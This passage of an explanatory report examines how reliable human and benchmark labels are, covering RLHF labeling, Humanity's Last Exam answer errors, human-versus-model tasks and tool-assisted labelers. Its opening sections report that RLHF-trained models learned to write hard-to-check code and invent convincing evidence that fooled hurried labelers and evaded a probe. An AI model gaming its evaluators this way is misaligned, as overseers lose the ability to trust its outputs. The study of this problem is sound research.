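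In one APPS problem, the program must decide whether a list of ones and minus ones can be rearranged so that a given stretch adds up to zero. The starting model's program passed 58.3% of the full set of tests, and its mistake was easy to see because it made the decision in a short, separate function. The trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full set, but it passed every test the labelers wrote. Its nested loops were hard to follow, so the labelers had to rely on those tests.

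The students also tended to look first for code that would crash in unusual cases, for example by reaching past the end of a list. The trained model made fewer of these errors. It could have learned all this without intending to deceive, since the reward favored any program that got past the checks.

On the reading task, the trained model wrote more consistent arguments and invented more convincing evidence than the starting model. One question was why a doctor who examined Parks, a character from another planet, did not become suspicious. The right answer was that Parks's people had almost the same anatomy as humans. Both models attributed it to his disguise and made up evidence. A labeler rejected the starting model's answer as unsupported but approved the trained model's because the evidence "directly states that Parks disguise was so good". The original text was on the same screen, but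 checking it would have taken time.

Wen and colleagues tried to detect the mistakes automatically with a probe, a small program that looks for signs of a wrong answer in the model's internal activity. The probe worked well on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but did little better than chance on the RLHF model.

### The faults in the reading experiment

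*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* presents its training method as "a standard RLHF pipeline". Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?*, examined the code and disagreed. During training, the code had cut each text to fit a limit of 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. They had GPT-4o rate whether the remaining text was enough to answer each training question, and it rated the text insufficient for 88.6% of them. The reward model received only the question, the two options and the argument, with none of the text.

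The language model could therefore seldom work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't identify it, so training could only make arguments sound more convincing. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained model chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then repeated the training with the general reward model, but showed both models the full text. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can handle longer texts, and had the model reason before choosing an answer. Correctness rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. When they cut the texts again but kept the other changes, correctness stayed close to chance but no longer fell, so most of the improvement came from access to the full text.

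In a reply published with the critique, the original researchers say they deliberately limited the reward model's information to simulate people who have no time to check a long text. They add that cutting texts is common where computing power is limited, and that they never directly rewarded deception. Chandna and colleagues answer that the paper mentions neither choice. They also say that judges in the earlier work the paper followed had help, such as a tool that verified quotations.

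The first part of the defense is reasonable, since many real labelers approve answers without checking the source. But a developer who wanted right answers would be unlikely to train a model on questions it couldn't answer. The reading result is best taken as evidence of what happens when neither the model nor its judge has the facts, and it is only weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF has this effect.

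Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human part of the study in their critique, so no one measured how many of their model's wrong answers a hurried reader would have approved. The model was still wrong 28% of the time, and as the example of the 100 programs shows, a model can become right more often while its remaining mistakes become harder to spot.

They have milder doubts about the programming result. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read programs. But they would be "somewhat surprised" if these faults explained most of the effect. The programming result is therefore the better evidence that training exploits weak checks, although it comes from one small model and ten students.

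### Too little time or too little knowledge

The readers mainly lacked time. At 250 words a minute, a text of 5,000 tokens takes about 15 minutes to read, and they had three. People without a time limit had answered the same questions well enough to supply the reference labels. It is less clear whether the students lacked time or skill. Ten minutes is short for a hard algorithmic problem, but a student who doesn't know the right method might miss the flaw even with an hour. Wen and colleagues varied neither the time limit nor the labelers' skill, so their experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

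The right remedy depends on whether labelers lack time or knowledge. Those short of time need a longer limit or fewer items, which targeted feedback can make practical. But labelers who don't know enough to judge an argument will mostly spend the extra minutes being persuaded by it.

Removing the time pressure doesn't guarantee careful checking, either. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026), 86 Python programmers, about two-thirds of them professional developers, judged assertions written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a function's result breaks a stated rule. Each programmer received ten short functions, each with an assertion, and had to decide whether each assertion was correct, with no tight time limit.

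The programmers recognized 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was about 4 on a five-point scale whether they were right or wrong. For one function, which returns the elements two lists share, 92% recognized the correct assertion and only 10% caught the incorrect one. The incorrect assertion looked plausible but failed when the first list contained the same number twice.

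Programmers who caught an incorrect assertion spent an average of 123 seconds on it, compared with 97 seconds for those who accepted it. Finding and confirming a mistake takes longer than accepting an assertion, so this difference doesn't prove that more time would have helped the second group. When ten other programmers thought aloud during the task, most of those who tried an example that might break the assertion already suspected it was wrong. Assertions that looked right got less scrutiny, and a longer time limit wouldn't change that. Kaufman and colleagues also found no sign that experienced programmers were more accurate, so experience may not be a good way to select labelers for this task.

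Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, recruited high school graduates to judge answers that the model DeepSeek R1 gave to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but seldom enough to solve the problem. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned a 25-cent bonus for each correct judgment.

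People who saw only the answer judged it correctly 53.8% of the time, barely better than guessing. When another model added an argument for the answer, people accepted 75% of right answers, up from 61%, and about 58% of wrong ones, up from 53%. With only 25 people in each group, the second increase could be due to chance. Overall accuracy with the arguments was only 58.3%, so they did much more to increase trust than to help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

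### Does the effect hold for newer models?

The newer studies confirm that people still miss many plausible mistakes. They don't show whether RLHF makes those mistakes harder to catch, because none compared the same model before and after training.

People's habits appear to be part of the problem. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) followed 77 people using a chatbot seeded with plausible false information. Those who relied on it too heavily tended to skim its replies and paste in whole passages, while more careful users reviewed them and copied only the parts they needed.

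The best evidence on newer models comes from programming. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of open-source software to review code changes written by models up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Maintainers are experts who decide which changes enter a project, and these four didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. They also reviewed changes by people that the projects had accepted years before. They approved only 68% of those, so METR adjusted the models' results to account for the maintainers' strictness.

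Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the automatic tests. Some rejections were about style, but others were because the change broke other code or didn't fix the reported problem. METR doesn't treat this as a fixed limit on what the models can do, since each had only one attempt and received no feedback. Still, a developer who used those tests as the only reward would train the next model to pass them, with no pressure to fix the faults that the maintainers found.

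## Wrong answers in an exam written by experts: Humanity's Last Exam

Specialists write some wrong reference answers even when they choose their own questions and have time to think. Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE, is a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions that developers widely use to compare models. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, which supplies labeled data to AI developers, organized the exam and recruited specialists to write the questions and reference answers. Auditors have estimated that about 15% to 29% of the answers are wrong or disputed, depending on the subject and on what they counted as wrong. Many of these answers got in because the organizers' method of selecting hard questions let wrong reference answers through more easily than right ones.

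### How experts wrote the questions and models filtered them

In *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the two organizers and the HLE Contributors Consortium report that nearly 1,000 people contributed questions, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. Each contributor supplied a question, a short answer that a program could check, and a written solution called a rationale. About a quarter of the questions are multiple choice, and the rest require an exact answer. Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam, biology and medicine 11%, physics 9% and chemistry 7%. The organizers paid $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and offered co-authorship of the paper to anyone whose question they accepted.

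Before a contributor submitted a question, leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, tried to answer it. A question with an exact answer went forward only if every model missed it, and a multiple-choice question only if at most one model got it right. The organizers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions met these criteria. Reviewers with graduate degrees then scored these questions and suggested improvements. The organizers and trained reviewers chose the final set from the roughly 6,000 candidates that remained.

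A model "missed" a question whenever its answer differed from the contributor's. If the contributor was mistaken and the models were right, the question passed, and only the human reviewers could then catch the mistake. Their instructions, which appear in Phan, Gatti and colleagues' *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), an earlier version of the organizers' paper, called for an "objectively correct, univocal answer" but did not require reviewers to verify a rationale in full if that would take more than five minutes. Five minutes is too short for most people, even in their own field, to check the solution to a question that every leading model has just missed.

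The organizers relied on a public "bug bounty" to find the remaining errors. They removed every error correctly reported by March 21, 2025, according to Scale AI's web page *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), and finalized the exam at 2,500 questions that April.

### How long does an opened ampule keep?

One disputed question asks how long a single-dose ampule of medicine remains usable after someone punctures it in a sterile environment. The reference answer is one hour. In the rationale, the contributor cites the United States Pharmacopeia, which sets standards for preparing sterile medicines, and argues that immediate use is best practice but the standard allows an hour.

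FutureHouse, an organization that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, looked up the standard and disagreed. By its reading, the one-hour limit applies to single-dose vials, and the contents of an ampule must be used immediately. An independent expert agreed with FutureHouse. A vial has a rubber stopper that a needle passes through, while an ampule is a glass container that stays open once the user snaps off its neck. The word "puncture" in the question therefore fits a vial better than an ampule. FutureHouse found a likely source of the confusion, a slide from a 2019 meeting of California's pharmacy regulator that could lead a reader to think the limit covers both.

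A reviewer with five minutes would have seen a rationale that named the right standard and carefully distinguished "immediately" from "one hour". To find the mistake, the reviewer would have had to open the standard and notice that the relevant passage was about a different container. The models that tried the question before submission all gave some answer other than one hour, and some of them may have said "immediately". FutureHouse adds that AI research tools often repeat the exam's answer after finding the slide. Those tools earn a point that a model would lose by reading the standard as FutureHouse does.

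Other disputes are harder to settle. In a multiple-choice question about what adult snakeflies, a group of predatory insects, have been recorded eating, the reference answer is nectar. FutureHouse found no good record of this. But the contributor had also reasoned by elimination, since several of the other options are plants or insects from New Zealand, where no snakeflies live. The organizers say some of their multiple-choice questions require only the most plausible option. Nectar may be defensible by that standard, but a reader who wants published evidence would reject it.

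### Why the audits give different figures

Each of the main auditors had a stake in the result. FutureHouse noticed the problems while testing its own agents on the exam, and wrong reference answers lower those agents' scores. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reported that FutureHouse combined human review with AI analysis, so its software helped find the faults. The organizers would prefer a low error rate for their own exam. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), who produced the corrected version *HLE-Verified*, work at Alibaba, whose Qwen models compete in the exam's rankings.

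| Auditor | Questions examined | What counted against an answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Text-only chemistry and biology | Peer-reviewed research directly conflicts with it | 29% (±3.7 points) |
| The organizers | A sample from the whole exam | An objection stands after discussion with the author | 15.4% |
| The organizers | Biology, chemistry and health | Several reviewers, taken together, disagree with it | About 18% |
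| The organizers | The same subset | One reviewer disagrees with it | 25% |
| Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 | The auditors can't positively confirm it | 668 confirmed, 1,143 revised, 689 uncertain |

The organizers got the 15.4% figure by having students from leading American universities solve the sampled questions in full. They used samples of 200 questions (300, according to Phan and colleagues), so chance alone could move the estimate by four or five points either way. The 15.4% figure covers every subject, and the organizers say experts tend to disagree more in medicine, which may explain part of the gap between 15.4% and 18%.

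The figures of 18% and 25% come from the same reviews and differ only in the rule for combining opinions. A small rate of mistaken objections would be enough to produce the difference. If three reviewers check each question, and each has a 3% chance of wrongly objecting to a sound answer, at least one of them will object to about 9% of the sound answers. If 82% of all answers are sound, these mistaken objections add seven points to the 18%.

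A lone dissenter can also be right. The organizers report several cases in which only one reviewer knew of something essential to confirming an answer, such as a decades-old paper. Similarly, only one reviewer might know of a paper that refutes an answer, and a majority vote would then keep the mistake. This is one reason specialists often settle such disagreements by discussion rather than by vote.

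The organizers also defend some answers by saying they come from contributors' own experiments, which outsiders can't easily confirm from the literature. If so, FutureHouse's figure is probably too high, since an answer can be true even when a published paper contradicts it. But the organizers describe every answer in the exam as "unambiguous and easily verifiable", and an answer that only its author can confirm is neither. Such an answer is of little use for marking models right or wrong, even if it is true.

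FutureHouse treated an answer as sound unless it found evidence against it, while Zhai and colleagues required evidence in its favor. In their review, outside experts judged the question, answer and rationale separately, several models attempted each question eight times, and internal reviewers made the decision. They confirmed 668 questions, 27% of the exam, so at least that many are sound.

When a question looked repairable, two teams of experts independently proposed corrections, models suggested others, and internal experts chose the final version. This produced 1,143 revisions, covering 46% of the exam, but many changed only the rationale or the formatting, so not all of them corrected a wrong answer. Zhai and colleagues limited repairs to mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science. They classed doubtful questions as uncertain if they came from fields where correctness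 is harder to establish. The 689 uncertain questions are mostly ones the auditors did not know enough to judge.

Some corrections are clear. One question described complete paralysis of the nerve that controls most eye movements, and the reference answer placed the damage in the reticular formation, a diffuse network in the brainstem. The corrected answer is the midbrain, where that nerve begins. Another correction is more debatable. It involves a technique in which one model drafts text and a second accepts or rejects each piece. The question was what the acceptance rate is when the same model does both jobs. The contributor answered "less than 1", because graphics chips produce slightly different numbers in the two roles. Zhai and colleagues changed this to exactly 1, which is right in theory, but an engineer who had run the test might well defend the original answer.

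### How a filter for hard questions collects wrong answers

If 50 of an exam's 1,000 questions have wrong reference answers, a model that correctly answers 95% of the other 950 misses about 48 of them. Provided that it never makes the same mistake as the examiner, it also appears to fail all 50 questions with wrong reference answers, so 50 of its about 98 apparent failures are the examiner's errors.

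In general, let *e* be the share of reference answers that are wrong and *a* the model's true accuracy, measured on questions whose reference answers are right. The model appears to fail all of the first group and a share 1 − *a* of the rest, so the wrong share among its apparent failures is

e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − a))

| Wrong reference answers in the whole set | a = 0% | a = 50% | a = 80% | a = 95% |
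|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 10% | 21% | 51% |
| 15% | 15% | 26% | 47% | 78% |

A model that knows nothing fails every question, so the share of wrong reference answers among its failures is the same as in the whole exam. As the model improves, it makes fewer real mistakes, but its correct answers are still marked wrong wherever the reference answer is wrong, so these questions make up a larger share of its failures. A mostly sound exam can therefore become a poor guide to what models can't do as they get stronger.

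The same arithmetic applies to the way the organizers built HLE. They logged 70,000 attempts, of which about 19%, or 13,000 questions, got past the models and reached the reviewers. If only 3% of the attempts had a wrong reference answer, and all of those got through, they would number 2,100 and make up 16% of the 13,000. This calculation is simplified, since contributors could revise a question and try again, and the reviewers later rejected most of the 13,000, presumably including many faulty ones. But the exam could have ended up with an error rate near the 15.4% that the organizers measured even if contributors weren't careless.

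FutureHouse blames the incentives, since contributors earned money and credit for questions that models couldn't answer. One of its examples is a question about which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of terrestrial matter. The reference answer is oganesson, an artificial element of which laboratories have made only five atoms. FutureHouse points out that chemists expect oganesson to be a solid, and that published figures for the Earth's noble gases leave it out. A model that gave the conventional answer would have been marked wrong, which would have helped the question get into the exam.

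The effect is easy to see on exams that models have nearly mastered, such as MMLU, an older multiple-choice exam on which leading models score above 90%. In December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder released a study in which they gave 5,406 MMLU questions to 12 models. They found the reference answer wrong on 63 of 69 disputed questions, as EconoTimes reported in *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). Those 63 errors are 91% of the disputed questions but only 1.2% of all questions tested.

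*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern. Physicists, mostly at Yale, examined questions on which GPT-5.6 Sol was marked wrong in every attempt. On three exams that draw on public sources, they attributed 148 of 152 cases to faults in the exam or its marking, and four to the model. Many of the faults were in automatic marking. One program gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the reference answer was (√6/18)P, which is equal.

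Checking a model's failures is thus an efficient way to find bad reference answers. In the exam of 1,000 questions, an auditor who checks the 98 failures finds 50 errors, while one who checks 98 random questions finds about five. But only the random check shows how common errors are in the whole exam. A developer who sends a strong model's failures to people for correction should expect many of those answers to be right. Similarly, RLTHF's hard pairs contained an unusual number of human mistakes.

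### Wrong answers that the model shares

The formula assumes that the model never gives the examiner's wrong answer, but it sometimes will if both learned from the same misleading source. Such shared mistakes kept some bad questions out of HLE while the organizers were building it. If the models had applied the one-hour limit for ampules, they would have matched the contributor's answer, and the organizers would have rejected the question as too easy. In a later audit, a shared mistake hides a bad question, because the model appears to get it right and an auditor who checks only the model's failures never sees it.

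If *s* is the share of wrong reference answers that the model reproduces, the wrong share among its apparent failures becomes

e(1 − s) / (e(1 − s) + (1 − e)(1 − a))

Suppose the model in the example reproduces 20 of the 50 wrong answers, so that *s* is 40%. Its apparent failures now include 30 of the examiner's errors and about 48 of its own, and the share that are the examiner's errors falls from 51% to 39%. The examiner's other 20 errors are among the about 923 questions that the model seems to have answered correctly. An auditor picking at random from those would have to check about 46 questions for each error found.

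The 2,500 questions and their reference answers are public, so a model can also reproduce wrong answers it has memorized and get credit for them. The organizers keep a separate private set of questions to detect memorization.

### Scores on the corrected questions

Zhai and colleagues tested models on the original and corrected versions of the text-only questions. In the table, "revised questions" are those where the question or the answer changed, excluding those where only the rationale was corrected.

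| Model | Whole exam, before → after | Revised questions, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% → 48.2% | 19.0% → 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% → 46.8% | 20.0% → 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% → 43.3% | 14.4% → 52.5% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% → 38.2% | 14.2% → 48.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% → 36.4% | 7.9% → 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% → 29.0% | 8.3% → 43.1% |

These models kept the same order, so the errors had distorted their scores more than their ranking. Alibaba's own Qwen3-Max gained no more than its competitors. The scores also roughly indicate how many revisions mattered. For most of the models, the gain on the whole exam is about 26% of the gain on the revised questions. If the rest of the exam stayed the same, about a quarter of the text-only questions must have had a change to the question or the answer. This estimate is far below the 46% that Zhai and colleagues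 revised in some way. It is close to FutureHouse's 29%, although this estimate covers all subjects and includes formatting repairs.

After correction, the weaker models found the revised questions much easier than the rest of the exam. Grok answered 43% of them correctly, compared with 29% of the whole exam. The selection effect predicts this, since models can be marked wrong on an easy question if its reference answer is wrong. But models also helped propose the corrections, which may have moved some of the new reference answers closer to the answers models tend to give. Experts made the final choice in each case, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

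The corrections also changed estimates of how well models judge their own certainty. The organizers had reported that models often gave wrong answers with high confidence. GPT-5.2's calibration error, which measures the mismatch between stated confidence and accuracy, fell from 63 to 28 on the revised questions, but only from 45 to 36 on the whole exam. Some of the apparent overconfidence therefore arose because confident, correct answers had been marked wrong, but much of it was real.

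The models' average confidence rose by 2 to 11 points after faulty question wording was corrected. Low confidence may therefore help auditors find unclear questions. It's less likely to reveal a clear question with a wrong reference answer, because a model that can answer correctly should still be confident.

The largest reported score gains are in physics, where Ansari and colleagues cut HLE's text-only physics questions from 202 to 116. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, Claude Fable 5's from 47.0% to 75.7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 41.0% to 64.9%. The 86 removed questions include some that were ambiguous or lacked a necessary assumption, so not all of them had answers that were proven wrong.

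Nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's gain could come from the deletions. If it had failed all 86 deleted questions, removing them alone would have raised its score to about 82%. The gain is fair only to the extent that those questions were faulty, and the physicists are well placed to judge that, because each reviewed questions from their own subfield. But they looked only at questions the model had failed, so any wrong reference answer it had matched stayed in and counted in its favor. The other models' gains don't prove the deleted questions were faulty, because questions that one model always fails tend to be hard for other models too, whether or not they are faulty.

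### The errors that remain

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) gives a better estimate for physics, because its reviewers didn't start from a model's failures. The team needed sound physics questions for a study of how well models check one another's reasoning, so they closely reviewed 99 text-only HLE questions that required several steps of reasoning and an exact answer. In 16 of them (about 16%), the reference answer was incorrect or made no physical sense. That is close to the organizers' 15.4% for the whole exam, although with 99 questions the true share could easily be seven points higher or lower. Yeadon had contributed to HLE, and his team reported the errors to the organizers.

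The team also dropped questions that had more than one defensible answer. One question, about how metal weakens under repeated loading, could be solved only by assuming a maximum number of load cycles. The reference answer assumed ten million, but one million is equally standard, and a model that used it would be marked wrong despite making no mistake in physics.

Mathematics affects the total most because it has the most questions. Zhai and colleagues judged the reference answers invalid for 37% of the mathematics questions they had not confirmed at the first stage, almost the same share as in biology and medicine (38%). In engineering and the humanities, they could not decide about most of the answers they had not confirmed, so the error rate there is largely unknown.

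If 15% of the original exam's reference answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score only 85%. A model could score higher on those 2,500 questions only by matching some of the wrong answers, either because it shared the contributors' mistakes or because it had seen the answers before. The organizers expect models to reach such a ceiling, and have announced HLE-Rolling, a version that they plan to update with corrections and new questions.

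## Questions people answer better than models, and what search tools add

Few people can check an answer in Humanity's Last Exam, but models also make mistakes that almost anyone could correct. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) set out to collect such mistakes in *Humanity's First Exam*, a Google project. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam. The answer is four, and models from several companies get it wrong. The researchers also gave their questions to people, so the results help show which hard cases an ordinary labeler can settle.

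### Four people, no tools

The questions cover 23 kinds of task, such as counting objects, reading text in pictures, sorting lists and following a chain of logic. A question qualified only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. It also had to be easy to explain and solvable without special knowledge, and a model's failure on it had to look absurd.

Four people answered each of 315 questions. They worked at their own pace with pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, and could not use calculators, search engines or chatbots, or copy and paste. The typical question took a minute and a half, and 80.3% of the 1,260 individual answers were right.

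A reviewer blamed 244 of the 248 wrong answers on the person answering and four on the question or its reference answer. Some were slips, as when three of four people left out or added a letter while listing the capital letters in a sentence. Others look more like shared errors. When a question asked about an event that never happened, three of four people named a real treaty, so a majority vote would also have been wrong.

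The errors also clustered on certain questions. If they had fallen at random, all four people would have been right on about 42% of the questions, but all four were right on 50.5%. Of the 248 errors, 156 came from 64 questions. People answered these correctly only 39% of the time, so hiring more labelers and counting votes would probably not have helped.

The reviewer may have judged people a little too harshly. In a later audit, the researchers dropped 115 of the 251 families of similar questions that had passed the human test, for reasons including ambiguous wording and wrong reference answers. Some of the errors attributed to people may have had the same causes.

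### Where people and models trade places

People did best on vision questions, getting 84% right compared with 83% for models. They did worst on "mathematical and algorithmic" questions (76%) and on reasoning and language (77%). Models got 98% of the mathematical and algorithmic questions right. This group includes simple sums, sorting lists, reversing strings of letters and following fussy formatting rules, which people find tedious rather than hard to understand.

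Kelly and colleagues also compared 19 narrower task types with at least five questions each. They ranked the tasks by human accuracy and by model accuracy, and the correlation between the two rankings was −0.64, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means the reverse order. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always solved. Models did poorly at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which were among the easiest tasks for people.

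The percentages for people and models aren't directly comparable, because the human figures cover all 315 questions and the model figures cover only 136 of them. The researchers removed the rest because they were faulty or because more than one of the four people missed them. The reversed order still seems sound, since the five models used to select the questions showed it across all 315.

The way the researchers chose questions may still have exaggerated the reversal. Models seldom fail at simple sums or sorting, so the researchers probably had to write longer or trickier questions to find ones that models got wrong, and people make mistakes on those too. With pictures, models failed plenty of questions that were still easy for people. The two rankings might be less opposed on ordinary questions.

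### The best models now beat a single person

The final exam consists of the 136 questions and three variants of each, 544 in all. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of them correctly. Individual people answered 90.8% of the original 136 correctly, even though the researchers had kept only questions that at least three of four people solved. Replacing all of this model's answers with one person's would therefore make the labels worse. Most of the 18 models tested came out after the researchers had finished writing the questions, which shows how quickly a human advantage can shrink.

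A person could still correct the model's few mistakes if the developer could find them. A common way to find them is to ask the model the same question several times and treat disagreement among its answers as a sign that it may be wrong. Based on the published scores, in four attempts GPT-6.2 Astra would be wrong every time on about 2.1% of the questions and wrong only some of the time on about 0.4%. Unless its wrong answers differed from one another, this method would miss most of its mistakes. It would work better with a weaker model such as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which would be wrong every time on 16% of the questions and only some of the time on 31%.

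Giving a model more time to reason is another alternative to paying a person, but how much it helps depends on the task. Kelly and colleagues measured how often a model solved a family of four questions, which required answering every question correctly on all four attempts. When Gemini 4 Carbon switched from low to high reasoning effort, its score rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and algorithmic families, but only from 67% to 70% on vision. Since more computing can fix many mistakes in sorting and counting letters, labelers' time is better used on visual mistakes, such as miscounting a row of mugs.

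### Opposite, unrelated or merely different

Other datasets confirm that difficulty for people is a poor guide to difficulty for models, though questions that are harder for people aren't usually easier for models. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) estimated the difficulty of questions from the results of more than 4,000 models on each of six public exams, using the Bradley–Terry formula with the model's ability and the question's difficulty as the two scores. It compared these estimates with human-based measures, such as school grade, experts' ratings and the number of steps in a solution. Most of the correlations were weak or absent. The number of steps had a correlation of 0.49 with model difficulty on one set of mathematics problems and −0.08 on another. The human-based measures are only proxies, since no one counted how many people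 got each question right.

Competition mathematics is a partial exception, because problems that are hard for people tend to be hard for models too. *RIDE* (2025) found a correlation of −0.52 between a problem's human difficulty rating and models' accuracy. An ordinary labeler is therefore unlikely to be able to help a model that is stuck on a hard problem.

Disagreement between people doesn't reliably show which cases a model will get wrong. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), which pooled studies of automatic marking of short answers, found no reliable link between how well human markers agreed and how well models did. It attributes this to people disagreeing when the marking rules are vague, while models make mistakes on things like children's spelling.

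### Labelers with search engines and chatbots

The people in Google's test had no tools, but paid labelers often do. *Skywork-Reward-V2* describes how Skywork AI used such labelers to build a large set of preference labels. Language models first wrote a description of each pair of answers. The description included the type of task, whether the question had an objective answer, how controversial it was, what the user probably wanted, and a short guideline for judging that pair. A labeler then corrected the description and chose the better answer.

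Labelers had to use a search engine for factual questions. For code, they had a language model run the program and check the result. They could also consult leading chatbots but had to make the decision themselves. If a labeler couldn't tell which answer was better, the team discarded the pair. Fewer than 20 trained people, including some of the researchers, did this work, and each pair took between ten seconds and five minutes.

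These labels then guided language models in labeling far more pairs. For each new pair, a program fetched up to eight similar pairs that people had already labeled and showed them to the model as examples. The researchers call this adaptive retrieval. It gives the model earlier human judgments and doesn't search the web for new facts about the question.

To compare methods, the team relabeled its human-checked pairs in four ways and measured how often the results matched the existing labels.

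| Who labeled the pairs | Agreement on objective pairs | Agreement on subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People alone | 81% | 76% |
| People with a language model | 87% | 77% |
| People with a language model and adaptive retrieval | 93% | 84% |

Adding a language model to people's work raised agreement by six points on objective pairs but only one point on subjective pairs. This would be expected if the model helps with facts and calculations but little with taste. Adaptive retrieval raised agreement by six points on objective pairs and seven on subjective pairs. Subjective pairs often have no fact to find, so much of the seven-point gain probably came from imitating the earlier labelers' preferences.

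### Why 93% agreement isn't 93% accuracy

The reference labels in this comparison came from people who used search engines and language models. A method that uses similar tools tends to match those labels even where they are wrong, while people working without such tools lose a point whenever they correctly disagree with a label. Adaptive retrieval has a further advantage because it takes its examples from the same collection of human labels.

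Suppose that 10% of the reference labels on objective pairs are wrong. As with Humanity's Last Exam, a method that scores above 90% must be repeating some of the errors. At 93% agreement, its accuracy could be from 83% to 97%, while people alone, at 81% agreement, could be right from 71% to 91% of the time. These ranges overlap, so the people working alone could be the more accurate group, although that is unlikely.

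A more independent test is whether the labels produce a better reward model. The Skywork team had the same labelers work on three similar batches of pairs, gave them more help each time, and then tested the resulting reward models on public benchmarks.

| What the labelers had | Reward model's average score |
|---|---|
| No new labels (starting point) | 71.0 |
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
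| Also the description and guideline | 72.1 |
| Also search engines and chatbots | 74.2 |

The batches differed by up to 0.6 points before anyone relabeled them, so the first gain may be noise. The 2.1-point gain from search engines and chatbots is less likely to be noise. But the test doesn't separate the effects of the two tools, and many of the benchmarks have machine-made labels, which could favor labelers who consulted a chatbot.

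Human input still made a large difference. In a related test, labels from language models working without human examples raised the score by only 0.1. When the team repeated its process for eight rounds, the best score in the last round was 74.5 without human guidance and 83.0 with it.

The researchers nevertheless came to prefer models for mathematics and code. They found models with strong reasoning faster and more reliable than their labelers, and a model can also run code to see whether it works. They add that labelers without specialist knowledge could not judge some pairs at all, so the only alternative to using models with tools was to pay experts. They based this preference on experience, since the agreement figures don't separate mathematics from other objective questions.

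Results on JudgeBench, a public benchmark of answer pairs, suggest why a question's subject matters. At its highest reasoning setting, OpenAI's o3-mini chose the right answer in every coding pair and 87.5% of the mathematics pairs, but in only 67.5% of the knowledge pairs. A labeler may be able to look up a fact that the model lacks and can't supply through better reasoning.

### What people gain from searching

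*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, compared an AI fact-checker with crowd workers who had no special training in fact-checking. Both judged whether 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies were accurate, and both could search the web. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, individual workers 75.1%, and the workers' majority vote 80.6%.

The AI checked each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of usable results that agreed on the most common verdict. On the 280 sentences where this share was 62% or less, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the workers' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. By the break-even rule, giving those sentences to people adds 280 × (0.713 − 0.605), or about 30 correct labels. Doing so raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% cutoff because it worked well on these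 same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

Choosing sentences on which the AI had low confidence worked here because its confidence was a fair guide to its accuracy, and because people, who could do their own research, had less trouble with those sentences than the AI did. The accuracy of the majority vote fell by nine points on them, while the AI's fell by 27.

The researchers then gave some workers the search results and quotations the AI had collected, but not its reasoning or verdict. Individual accuracy on the doubtful sentences rose from 69.3% to 73.3%. It rose eight points on sentences the AI had judged correctly and did not fall on the others. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict removed the overall benefit, because workers then copied more of its mistakes.

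In a larger round with the search results and quotations, the majority vote reached 84.5% on the doubtful sentences, and the combined system reached 91.3% on the whole set. Some of this improvement may have come from practice, since people from earlier rounds could take part again. Practice at checking facts may help as much as a better tool, because in a later round individual workers without help were right 82.7% of the time on the whole set, up from 75.1%, and the AI's evidence no longer made a measurable difference.

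In a smaller study, *CANDY*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) directly estimated what a search engine adds. They asked 48 people with four levels of education to judge 140 Chinese news claims. Some worked alone and others searched with Baidu. Half of the claims dated from after GPT-4o's training data ended.

| Who judged the claims | Older claims | Newer claims |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary education, alone | 58.3% | 61.7% |
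| Elementary education, with search | 68.7% | 72.3% |
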